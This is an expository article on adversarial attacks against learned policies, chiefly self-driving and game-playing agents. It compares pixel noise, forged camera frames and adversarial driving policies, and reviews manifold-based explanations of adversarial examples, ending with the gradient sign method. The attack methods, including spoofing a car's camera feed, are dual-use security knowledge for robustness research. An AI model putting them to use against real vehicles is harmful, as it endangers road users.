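# Natural-looking adversarial observations and pixel perturbations in attacks on learned policies

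## Policies, observations and what counts as natural

A learned policy is a rule, almost always a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions. Such policies play games, steer cars and robots, and operate computers. An attacker who controls even part of what a policy observes can often cause a bad action without changing the network. The best-known attacks add faint noise to an image. Others use observations that look like ordinary views of the world, which people tend to call "natural" or "realistic". Both words have several meanings, and a defence that works against attacks that are natural in one sense may be useless against attacks that are natural in another.

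A camera-guided self-driving car approaches a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead and should brake. One attacker adds a small number to each pixel value of the camera image. A person would notice a little grain at most, but the car drives on. Another attacker replaces the image with a forged one that shows an empty crossing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this example to illustrate their image-generating attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. A third attacker leaves the image unaltered and drives a second car slowly past the crossing at an odd angle. The pedestrian stays in full view, but the first car's policy has never had to act on a scene like this one, and it fails to brake. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes driving agents trained to attack this way,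 with one reward for collisions and another for driving off the road.

### The decision problem and its two attackers

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting step by step in an environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write it as (S, A, R, p, γ). S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. The function p gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in each state, and its designers train it to achieve a high total discounted reward. For the car, the reward might be progress along the road minus a large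 penalty for a crash.

Strictly, the state is the full condition of the world, and the observation is what the sensors deliver. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is part of the state but does not appear in the image. Much of the work on attacks treats the image as the state, and the definitions below do the same.

The policy under attack is the victim. The adversary is the attacker, or an agent that the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues model an adversary that changes only observations, as a function ν that puts a false state ν(s) in place of the true state s:

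a ~ π( · | ν(s)),  s′ ~ p( · | s, a)

The victim picks its action a based on the false state, but a and the true state determine what happens next. In one example, a car relies on a faulty position reading, plans a route that would be safe from the reported position, and hits a wall. In a toy problem with three states, an adversary can reduce the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still earns something. An adversary without limits would make the problem trivial, so the false state ν(s) must lie in a set B(s) of permitted substitutes, usually close neighbours of the true state s.

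Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, start instead from a game between two players, in which the adversary has actions of its own:

a_v ~ π_v( · | s),  s′ ~ T( · | s, a_adv, a_v)

Here π_v is the victim's policy, and T gives the probability of the next state after both players act. There is no ν, so the victim observes the true state, which the adversary has helped produce. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make one particular victim fail in this way.

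### Measuring how far an image has moved

For images, B(s) is usually a ball: every image within some distance ε of the true one. This ε is the perturbation budget. Write δ for the change to the image, with one entry δᵢ per pixel value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two distances are common:

- maximum-pixel distance: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- Euclidean distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, limit the maximum-pixel distance to keep the altered image perceptually similar to the original. This distance is a rough proxy for perceptual distance, because the two can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders.

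Sun and colleagues feed their policies greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 values. Noise that shifts every value by 15/255, the larger of the budgets they test, has a maximum-pixel distance of 0.059 and a Euclidean distance of 84 × 15/255 ≈ 4.9. If an attacker instead erases a pedestrian who covers 40 pixels, changing each by half of the brightness range, the maximum-pixel distance is 0.5, more than eight times that of the noise. The Euclidean distance is 0.5 × √40 ≈ 3.2, which is less than that of the noise. A guarantee for every image within a maximum-pixel budget of 15/255 therefore covers the noise but not the erased pedestrian.

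Sun and colleagues compared altered frames with true ones in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, using SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Noise with a budget of 15/255 scored about 0.75. Their forged frames, which can add or remove a car, scored between 0.990 and 0.999. SSIM is averaged over the whole frame, so a change to a few pixels can alter which action is right while barely lowering the score.

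A perturbation budget is also hard to interpret without its units. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked the steering network of a small wheeled robot with ε = 1, measured on inputs already divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. On the original brightness scale, this limit is about 57 of 255 levels, more than a fifth of the full range. A limit that large is hard to reconcile with their description of such perturbations as imperceptible.

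### The data manifold

A budget limits the attacker to images close to one true image, while a different approach starts from where real images lie. Nearly all combinations of pixel values are meaningless static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data lie on or near a much lower-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses the example of face photographs, where moving along the surface changes the expression or pose and yields another face, while points elsewhere are mostly noise. An on-manifold attack moves along the surface to another plausible input, and an off-manifold attack leaves the surface.

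*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many dimensions image datasets fill. If data fill d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r of a point grows as r to the power d, so the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours yield an estimate of d. Images in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, have 150,528 pixel values each in the paper's set-up, but their estimated dimension is between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours are used.

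The manifold hypothesis remains disputed, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge, and their method cannot by itself establish that images lie near a manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that common image collections look more like several disconnected manifolds of differing dimension than a single surface. That seems right for driving, where far fewer things can vary on an empty motorway than at a crowded junction. The idea of a manifold is still useful, but nobody has worked out the manifold's shape for images from a car's camera.

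### Four properties under one word

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes the observations behind adversarial policies as lying on the manifold of naturally occurring data, unlike the physically unrealistic images in most earlier work. The contrast is sound, but "natural" here covers at least four properties. An observation may be close to the true image, plausible to a person, reachable in the environment, or common in training, and it can have some of these properties without the others.

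Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguished closeness from plausibility in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by listing rules that an attacker might have to obey. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an input drawn from the data and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. A looser rule requires only that the content survive. For example, someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture, provided that viewers can still follow the fight. Under a third rule, "non-suspicious input", the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for real. Closeness does not matter under this rule because nobody has an original to compare with. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. The car supports this complaint because its passengers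 look through the windscreen and not at the camera feed. Closeness to the true image therefore hides the attack only from a checker that has both the true image and the altered one.

Reachability depends on the environment, not on the viewer. A person glancing at a frame might accept a car that floats slightly above the road, though no sequence of events would put it there. A real scene can also look absurd.

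How often an observation appeared in training depends on the victim policy. A junction that is routine for a policy trained in one city can be absent from the training data of a policy trained in another.

### Valid states and realistic states

Sun and colleagues give reachability an exact form. The set of valid states is

S* = { s ∈ S : some policy π has d_π(s) > 0 }

where d_π(s) is the share of time that the environment spends in state s under policy π, from its usual starting conditions. Any positive share will do, under any policy, however foolish. Read literally, a long-run share gives no weight to states that an agent passes through once and never revisits. Their plain-language version, every state that some policy can reach from the start, is the more useful one. The definition also covers a single agent. With a second driver on the road, the sensible extension is to let both policies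 vary, since otherwise a state that only a malicious driver could create would not count as valid.

Nobody can list S* for a camera, so Sun and colleagues add a looser notion. A state is realistic if it lies within a fixed threshold of some valid state:

Sʳ = { s ∈ S : ‖s − Proj(s)‖₂ ≤ threshold }

Proj(s) is the valid state nearest to s. Every valid state is realistic because its distance to Proj(s) is zero. The formula doesn't include the true state, so an image of an empty crossing is realistic even when a pedestrian is on the crossing. Very faint noise can also count as realistic. Shifting every pixel by 1/255 moves an 84 × 84 image by at most 0.33, so the result is realistic under any threshold above that. A further definition separates forgery from noise by saying that an observation changes the semantics if its nearest valid state is not the true state. The forged crossing meets this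 definition because its nearest valid state is an empty crossing, while faint noise normally doesn't because its nearest valid state is still the true one.

In experiments, they replace the distance to S* with the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild clean images. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Their attack lowers this same error while it generates an image, which partly explains why it scores well on realism.

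A forged image can be realistic without being physically achievable at the moment it is shown. For example, an image of an empty crossing is realistic, but if a pedestrian is on the crossing a few metres ahead, nothing any driver does can clear it before the next camera frame. Only someone who edits the feed can make that frame show an empty crossing.

A reachable state can be far outside the training distribution. Suppose a valid arrangement of traffic has a one in ten billion chance of occurring at each training step. The longest-trained victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained for 1,360 million steps. Over that many steps, such a state would occur 0.14 times on average, so most training runs would never include it. An adversary who can steer towards it may be able to produce it every time. Gleave and colleagues found that their adversaries, using only natural observations,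 pushed the internal activity of victim networks well away from its usual pattern.

An attacker can also choose to stay closer to ordinary traffic. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, built a test platform in which a surrounding car picks one of 32 candidate paths by the score

p · c^(w_c) · e^(−w_j J)

Here p is the probability that a model of recorded traffic assigns to the path, c is higher when the path would hit the victim sooner, J penalises jerky motion, and w_c and w_j are weights. Because the factors multiply, a path that real drivers would almost never take scores close to zero, no matter how dangerous it is. The platform generates its camera images from the simulated traffic, so the tested policies receive observations that are realistic but not strictly natural.

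The table sets the three attacks on the car against the four properties.

| | Noise on the image | Forged image, pedestrian removed | Another driver's manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the true image | Yes, within the budget | Not by maximum-pixel distance; often yes by Euclidean distance | Identical, since nobody edits it |
| Plausible to a person | Yes if faint; larger budgets show as grain | Yes, if well made | It is a real scene, though it may look odd |
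| Reachable in the environment | Almost never, as an exact image | A similar scene is, at another moment | Yes |
| Common in training | The scene may be; the noise pattern is not | Often yes | Often no |

The forged image also differs from the other two attacks in that driving on is the correct response to it, because it shows no pedestrian. Under the noise, and during the other driver's manoeuvre, the pedestrian is still in the picture and the policy responds wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues, who projected false lane lines onto a track, also argue that the model works properly on its input and that the input is the problem. More training on single images cannot solve this problem unless the policy learns to stop at every empty crossing. The policy needs to get the missing information from another source, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

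### What each attacker must be able to do

Noise and forgery both require write access, meaning the ability to change data between the sensor and the policy. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, demonstrated this in a test car. An attacker with a foothold in the vehicle's internal network, between the camera and the driving computer, can insert false stop signs or red lights into the video. Gleave had called such low-level access "rarely possible", but after this demonstration the phrase is better read as a judgement about the effort required. Peri and Wool do assume that the link has no cryptographic protection. A camera that signed its frames would block both noise and forgery added in transit, but it would not stop another driver from influencing the policy through how they drive.

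Research papers often give attackers much more than write access. Sun and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who has the victim's policy, knows its defences, observes the true state at every step and writes the observation before the policy acts. Peri and Wool's attacker can alter a copy of the previous frame but cannot intercept, edit and deliver the current one in time. Sun and colleagues' image generator takes about 0.2 seconds per image, in which time a camera running at 30 frames a second records six frames. Adversarial noise can also be slow to compute. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed it with ten rounds of optimisation on the robot's own processor, processing time rose by 3,360% and the frame rate fell by 68.5%.

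Extra sensors give limited protection against a forged object because, according to Peri and Wool, driving software often reacts to a confident detection from a single sensor. One false stop sign can therefore be enough to trigger a reaction. The same rule should make hiding a real object harder, because if an attacker erases a pedestrian from one camera's view, the car's other sensors may still detect the pedestrian.

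False data can also reach the victim through information shared between cars. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share what their sensors detect. In simulation, the researchers altered the shared data to shift the position of a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the victim's lane, moving it aside. The victim braked late in four of ten runs, and the time left before a collision dropped from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

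Some attackers alter objects in the scene, which gives them a kind of access between editing the feed and merely driving. *Off the Rails* (2026), an attack on networks that plan a car's path, sets different limits for each kind of access. The digital attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. The attacker who places a patch on a surface in view of the car may choose any colours for it but cannot change anything outside it. Nguyen and colleagues also altered the scene, by projecting lane lines. These lines shifted the robot's steering signal by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.42 for the optimised noise, in ten trials of each at walking pace or slightly faster. Patches and projections produce natural observations in the strict sense, because the camera records what is in front of it, although a garish patch can still look wrong to passers-by.

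The second driver needs no access to the car. Gleave and colleagues write that other road users cannot add noise to chosen pixels or "make a building disappear". They can only act, and physics determines what the camera records. Financial markets work the same way. A trader's orders appear in the victim's data feed, but the trader cannot alter other traders' orders.

This attacker does need practice. Gleave and colleagues let theirs play without limit against a fixed victim, whose actions it could observe but whose weights it could not. A fixed victim is in effect part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can use standard reinforcement learning to search for a way to win. That much practice would be conspicuous and dangerous on a public road, so a real attacker would probably want a copy of the victim or a good simulator. A fixed victim is a more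 believable assumption than unlimited practice, since developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it.

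## Geometry: errors on and off the data manifold

A neural network produces an output for every possible combination of pixel values, but training corrects that output only on natural data and inputs close to it. The network can therefore respond strongly to changes that never occur in nature. A pixel attacker can exploit those responses, while an attacker who only acts in the world must find natural observations on which the policy is already wrong. Most research on this difference concerns classifiers, which assign an image to one of several classes, because their errors are easier to count than a policy's.

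### A worked example

Suppose an input has 102 coordinates. Natural data vary in two of them, x₁ and x₂. The other 100, z₁ to z₁₀₀, are always zero, so the data manifold is the plane on which every z is zero. The true label is positive when x₁ is above zero and negative when it is below. A trained network computes

score = x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀)

and answers "positive" when the score is above zero.

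The natural point (1, 0) scores 1, which gives the right answer. If an attacker sets every z to −0.03, the z coordinates sum to −3 and the score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is now wrong even though x₁ and x₂ have not changed. A defender can undo this by projection, which replaces an input with the nearest point on the manifold. Here projection sets every z back to zero and restores the score to 1. Diffusion denoisers, which use an image generator to clean an observation before the policy acts, are approximate projections.

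The natural point (0.4, −1) scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The negative sign is wrong because x₁ is positive, and projection doesn't correct it because the point is already on the plane. An attacker who can make this point occur needs no access to the z coordinates. Projection also fails if the attacker sends the forged point (−1, 0) in place of (1, 0), since the forged point is on the plane too.

Starting from (1, 0), the shortest move that brings the score to zero has a Euclidean length of 0.195, and the z coordinates account for 95% of its effect. An attacker who must stay on the plane has to move 0.894, more than four times as far. The unrestricted move is shorter because there are a hundred z coordinates, each with half the weight of x₁. When they all shift by the same amount, their effects on the score add up, while the length of the combined shift grows only with the square root of their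 number.

It may seem odd that a network would give any weight to coordinates that carry no information. Training changes each of these weights in proportion to the coordinate it multiplies, so a weight that multiplies zero in every training example stays at its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie on a flat subspace, leaving ℓ of the d input directions empty. At any natural input, the slope of the output along the empty directions is, with high probability, at least

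√( kℓ / 2md )

where m is the number of hidden neurons and k is the number active at that input. If half the neurons are active and nearly every direction is empty, the slope is at least about 0.5, however many training examples there are.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single small perturbation can flip the answer on many inputs, just as setting every z to −0.03 lowers the score of every natural point by 1.5. The proof requires far more empty directions than neurons. For images with 3,072 values, it covers networks of at most about eight hidden neurons, so it demonstrates a mechanism but supports few conclusions about networks in use. Real photographs also never leave a direction completely empty, but they come fairly close. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 3,072 values each, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance.

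The same analysis points to two remedies: starting from smaller random weights and penalizing the squared size of the weights. The penalty shrinks the idle weights because no training example counteracts it. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the need for either remedy. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved for similar networks that the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input makes the network more vulnerable to off-manifold perturbations without changing its accuracy on natural data.

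### Attacks that leave the manifold and attacks that stay on it

Testing whether real attacks behave like the z coordinates requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold is known. A program makes each image by picking one of ten letters in one of 1,000 typefaces, then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating it. Changing these settings moves an image along the manifold, and an altered image can be projected onto the manifold by searching for the settings that best reproduce it. For three real datasets, of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold by training a separate image generator for each class. Each generator encodes an image as a short list of numbers, its latent code, and decodes that list back into an image.

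An ordinary attack that could change any pixel of a FONTS image by up to 0.3 of the brightness range moved images off the manifold at almost a right angle. Projecting the attacked images back onto the manifold nearly always gave the originals. The result was the same for the handwritten characters, whose manifold was estimated more crudely from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

For the on-manifold attack, Stutz and colleagues searched over latent codes instead of pixels:

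maximise loss( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here z is the image's latent code, ζ the change to it, dec the decoder, f the classifier and y the true label. Because each decoder produces images of only one class, the altered image should keep its true label. This attack removed the tail from a handwritten 8 and the collar from a pullover. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, but they appeared in every dataset.

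They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the error on ordinary test images fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the pixel attack's success rate barely changed. The same would happen in the worked example, where more data on the plane would correct the weight on x₂ but leave the weights on the z coordinates unchanged.

From this, Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", meaning accuracy on new natural data. An on-manifold adversarial example has a non-zero probability of occurring naturally, so it is an ordinary mistake that an attacker searched for. This seems right about the kind of error, but a low test error doesn't necessarily make a network safe. Test error weights each mistake by how often the input occurs, which an attacker has no reason to do. The attack Stutz and colleagues used on FONTS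 finds hard images regardless of how likely they are. The link between on-manifold robustness and generalization was also weaker for clothing than for letters, and for faces the generators were so poor that most on-manifold examples did not look very realistic.

If these attacks expose ordinary mistakes, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. On FONTS it did, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller for handwritten characters and disappeared for clothing, where the generators fitted less well. It returned when the researchers replaced the generator with worst-case shifts, rotations and similar transformations. Training on pixel attacks lowered ordinary accuracy, and classifiers trained that way needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to make up the difference. Stutz and colleagues suggest that such a classifier must learn to handle noise patterns as well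 as the task itself.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for why the nearest error off the manifold is so close. In this model, the decision boundary, the surface on which a classifier's answer changes, lies almost flat against the image manifold. It is usually drawn instead as a wall between two clusters of images, such as cats and guacamole.

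Training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, corrections to misclassified images pull the boundary towards the data manifold until it lies along it. In the second, slower phase, training forms shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes below the cat images and above the guacamole images. This is easier when the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, because the dimples can then be shallow. The same steepness means that a very short perpendicular step takes a cat image across the boundary. The step looks like noise because it does not move the image towards any real picture of guacamole.

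Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. They also approximated the manifold with autoencoders, split pixel attacks into components along the manifold and perpendicular to it, and ran a separate attack restricted to the manifold. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the digit collection MNIST, alongside the same quantities for the worked example.

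| | Worked example | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an unrestricted attack's effect that comes from its on-manifold part | 5% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length of an on-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one | 4.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Length of an unrestricted attack, relative to its on-manifold part | 4.6 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The last ratio, for random noise | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

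The attacks were nearly perpendicular to the manifold (third row), but this is weak evidence for the model. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional surface, and on MNIST and ImageNet it was more perpendicular than the attacks (fourth row). The distances in the second row are better evidence because they measure how far an attacker has to move an image. On ImageNet, however, the autoencoder's copy of a photograph was on average 38.8 away from the original, whereas the on-manifold attack moved the photograph by only 0.85. "On-manifold" here therefore means parallel to an approximate surface some distance from the photograph. The on-manifold changes to the smaller images still made visual sense, for example painting grass blue to turn a plane into a ship.

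The model does not explain why an attack computed on one network often works on another. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) attribute failed transfers to drift away from the manifold, where the boundaries of different networks agree less.

A newer test concerns the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to one class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and altered it until a network gave it a probability above 0.9 of being, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how widely the finished images spread, using the participation ratio

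(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j and D is the number of directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and D if every direction has the same variance. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it came to about 3,060 out of 3,072. For natural images of one class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, those that resisted pixel attacks better had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust.

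This fits the dimpled manifold model well, since in that model the network classifies huge volumes of meaningless images on either side of the manifold as cats or guacamole. But the evidence is correlational, and the method may inflate the numbers. The starting noise is spread equally in every direction, so if a small change is enough to produce a "cat", the finished images keep that spread. Robustness was also measured as accuracy under pixel changes of at most 8/255, and a network could score well on that measure and still misclassify natural images.

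### What adversarial training neglects

In the dimpled-manifold model, adversarial training on pixel attacks mostly deepens the dimples. It moves the boundary further away in the perpendicular direction and changes little else, so errors on the manifold should survive it. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found roughly that. They trained networks on pixel attacks, on attacks that alter a generator's latent code, or on both, and then measured accuracy under each attack. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

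| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | On-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On on-manifold attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training on one attack gave little or no protection against the other, while training on both kept nearly all the benefit of each. The last two columns do not show which attack is stronger in general, because the attacks' budgets are not comparable. The pixel attack had a budget of 8/255 per pixel, and the on-manifold attack had a budget of 0.1 in the latent code, where a small change can greatly alter many pixels.

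In the first column, ordinary accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, which doesn't fit the claim that on-manifold training improves it. On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues got the opposite result, a rise from 74.72% to 78.10%. The quality of the generator may explain the difference, as it seems to have done for Stutz and colleagues. A result from a different task is at least consistent with that explanation. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes training a detector of AI-generated pictures on fakes made by adversarially altering an image generator's starting noise. Average accuracy rose from 79.19% to 94.63%, and training on pixel attacks helped much less. The fakes in this task come from a generator, so that generator captures the manifold of its own fakes exactly.

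Xiao and colleagues also proved why adversarial training would neglect the manifold, for data in which each class has a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. In their model, the loss depends on a point's squared displacement divided by the variance of the data in that direction. A short step in a direction where the data hardly vary therefore raises the loss far more than the same step in a direction where they vary widely. Adversarial training looks for the highest loss within its budget, so it keeps finding off-manifold steps and seldom meets the others. The trained model ends up multiplying the variance λ that it assigns to each direction by

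1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √( 1/(Lλ) + 1/4 )

where L is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. With L = 1, a variance of 100 grows by 2%, while a variance of 0.01 grows about 110-fold.

In the worked example, this kind of training would drive the weights on the z coordinates towards zero. The attack on (1, 0) would then fail even without projection, but the point (0.4, −1) would still score −0.1.

One experiment by Xiao and colleagues seems to contradict the dimpled manifold model. They confined one attack to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most and another to the 500 in which they vary least, with the same Euclidean budget for both. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 12% accuracy under the first attack and 22% under the second, so the on-manifold attack was stronger, whereas Shamir and colleagues had found on-manifold attacks several times harder. The most likely explanation is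 that the two groups defined the manifold differently. Shamir and colleagues gave it 128 dimensions for CIFAR-10. If 216 directions hold 95% of the variance, then images hardly vary in many of the top 500. The text of Xiao and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which attack did more damage to the adversarially trained network, so that comparison is inconclusive.

### Rare errors close to almost every point

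If on-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes, a network that almost never makes mistakes might be safe from an attacker who stays on the manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), often cited as "Adversarial Spheres", examined this possibility using a dataset whose manifold is known exactly. Every point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere each point is on. The attack moves along a sphere, so every input it produces is a possible data point, and projecting that input onto the manifold would leave it unchanged.

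A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and still so near. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions. To keep the errors as far as possible from the average point, the best arrangement is to gather them all in one cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off the sphere. In high dimensions, though, any single coordinate of a random point is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 500 that is 0.045, so whichever way the cap faces, nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator halfway between the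 cap and its opposite pole. A cap with share μ begins Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) standard deviations from that equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

If the errors form a cap covering 0.001 of a sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is 3.09/√500 ≈ 0.14 of the radius. Any other arrangement of the same share of errors would make this average shorter. In three dimensions, a cap covering the same share would leave an average distance of about 1.3 times the radius.

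Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. To double that distance from 0.14 to 0.28, the error rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about three in ten billion. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on datasets of various sizes, and wherever they could estimate an error rate, the distances were close to the bound, which makes it hard to blame a particular design. However, one simple network, whose hidden units square their inputs, reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. With a million training points it still made no errors in 20 million tests, although more than half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs.

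How far this applies to images is doubtful, partly because of a result from Gilmer and colleagues themselves. For MNIST digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of digits would allow errors to be five times further away than they are, so something about networks or their training must bring them closer. Unlike a sphere, which is the same in all directions, digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise concludes that the bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

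*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the spheres as under-sampled, which is fair because fifty million points are very few for a surface on which thousands of random points are all more than a radius apart.

The number of dimensions also matters. With n = 40, which is within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet photographs, the bound for an error rate of 0.001 rises to 0.49. The attack on the spheres found no errors below 100 dimensions. Photographs do not lie on a sphere, so these figures can only suggest that this kind of concentration has less effect on the manifold of photographs than the thousands of pixels might imply. Researchers have separately tested, in simulated robot games, whether policies with more dimensions in their observations are easier to defeat.

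### From classifiers to policies

All of these experiments except those on FONTS and the spheres use an approximate manifold, and the disagreement over CIFAR-10 shows that the choice of approximation can change which attack looks stronger. Errors are also harder to define for a policy than for a classifier of labeled images, because an action is good or bad only through its consequences. For example, a car that fails to brake in one camera frame can usually brake in the next.

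The reverse can also happen, because a policy's errors compound over time. If a policy errs on one frame in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 frames is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 frames is about 33 seconds of driving. Real errors are not independent. Consecutive frames look alike, so a policy that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next. One bad action can also put the car in a situation that good driving would have avoided. The policy had little training on such situations, so further errors are more likely. An error rate measured on single images, or on states from normal driving, doesn't account for these effects.

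Acting over time also changes what the attacker can do. In the classifier experiments, an on-manifold attacker could jump only to nearby points. A second driver on the road has to change the scene gradually, but has no perturbation budget and can steer it a long way along the manifold over several seconds. The distance from a typical observation to the nearest error, which the spheres theorem bounds and the dimpled manifold is meant to explain, is therefore a poor measure of how safe the policy is from this attacker. It matters more whether any sequence of moves open to the other driver leads to a state that the policy gets wrong.

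## Experiments with pixel perturbations and the defences they produced

In early 2017 two research groups independently tested whether the noise that fools image classifiers also fools trained policies, and found that it does, at levels no viewer could detect. Later researchers built stronger attacks and then defences against them. Most of them kept the original set-up, in which the attacker changes the victim's input but not the world itself, and a small perturbation budget limits each change. The defences assume that the attacker stays within that budget.

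### The gradient sign method on a policy

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed the fast gradient sign method from image classification. To attack one frame, it goes through these steps:

1. Run the policy on the true frame and record the probability of each action.
2. Treat the most probable action as the right answer.
3. Compute a loss J that grows as the policy gives that action less probability.
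4. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives the effect on J of a small increase in each pixel value.
5. Raise each pixel by ε where its gradient is positive and lower it by ε where it is negative.

In symbols, the perturbation is

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

where x is the frame, θ the network's weights and y the action probabilities. Step 2 assumes that the victim plays well, because the attacker has no other label to work from. One kind of victim also needs an adjustment. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the total future reward of each action, called its Q-value, and always takes the action with the highest. A tiny pixel change usually leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities, but only for computing the attack.

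The method treats the network as linear near the true frame. For a linear output with weights w₁ to wₙ, the attack changes the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the most that the budget allows. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights follow a bell curve, the attack's effect is about 0.8√n times the typical effect of random noise, or 34 times for a frame of 42 × 42 pixels.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared random noise with gradient sign noise on a policy trained to play the Atari game Pong. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, while 0.05 or more severely damaged play. Gradient sign noise defeated the policy at far lower levels, with a budget of 0.001 in most of the tests.

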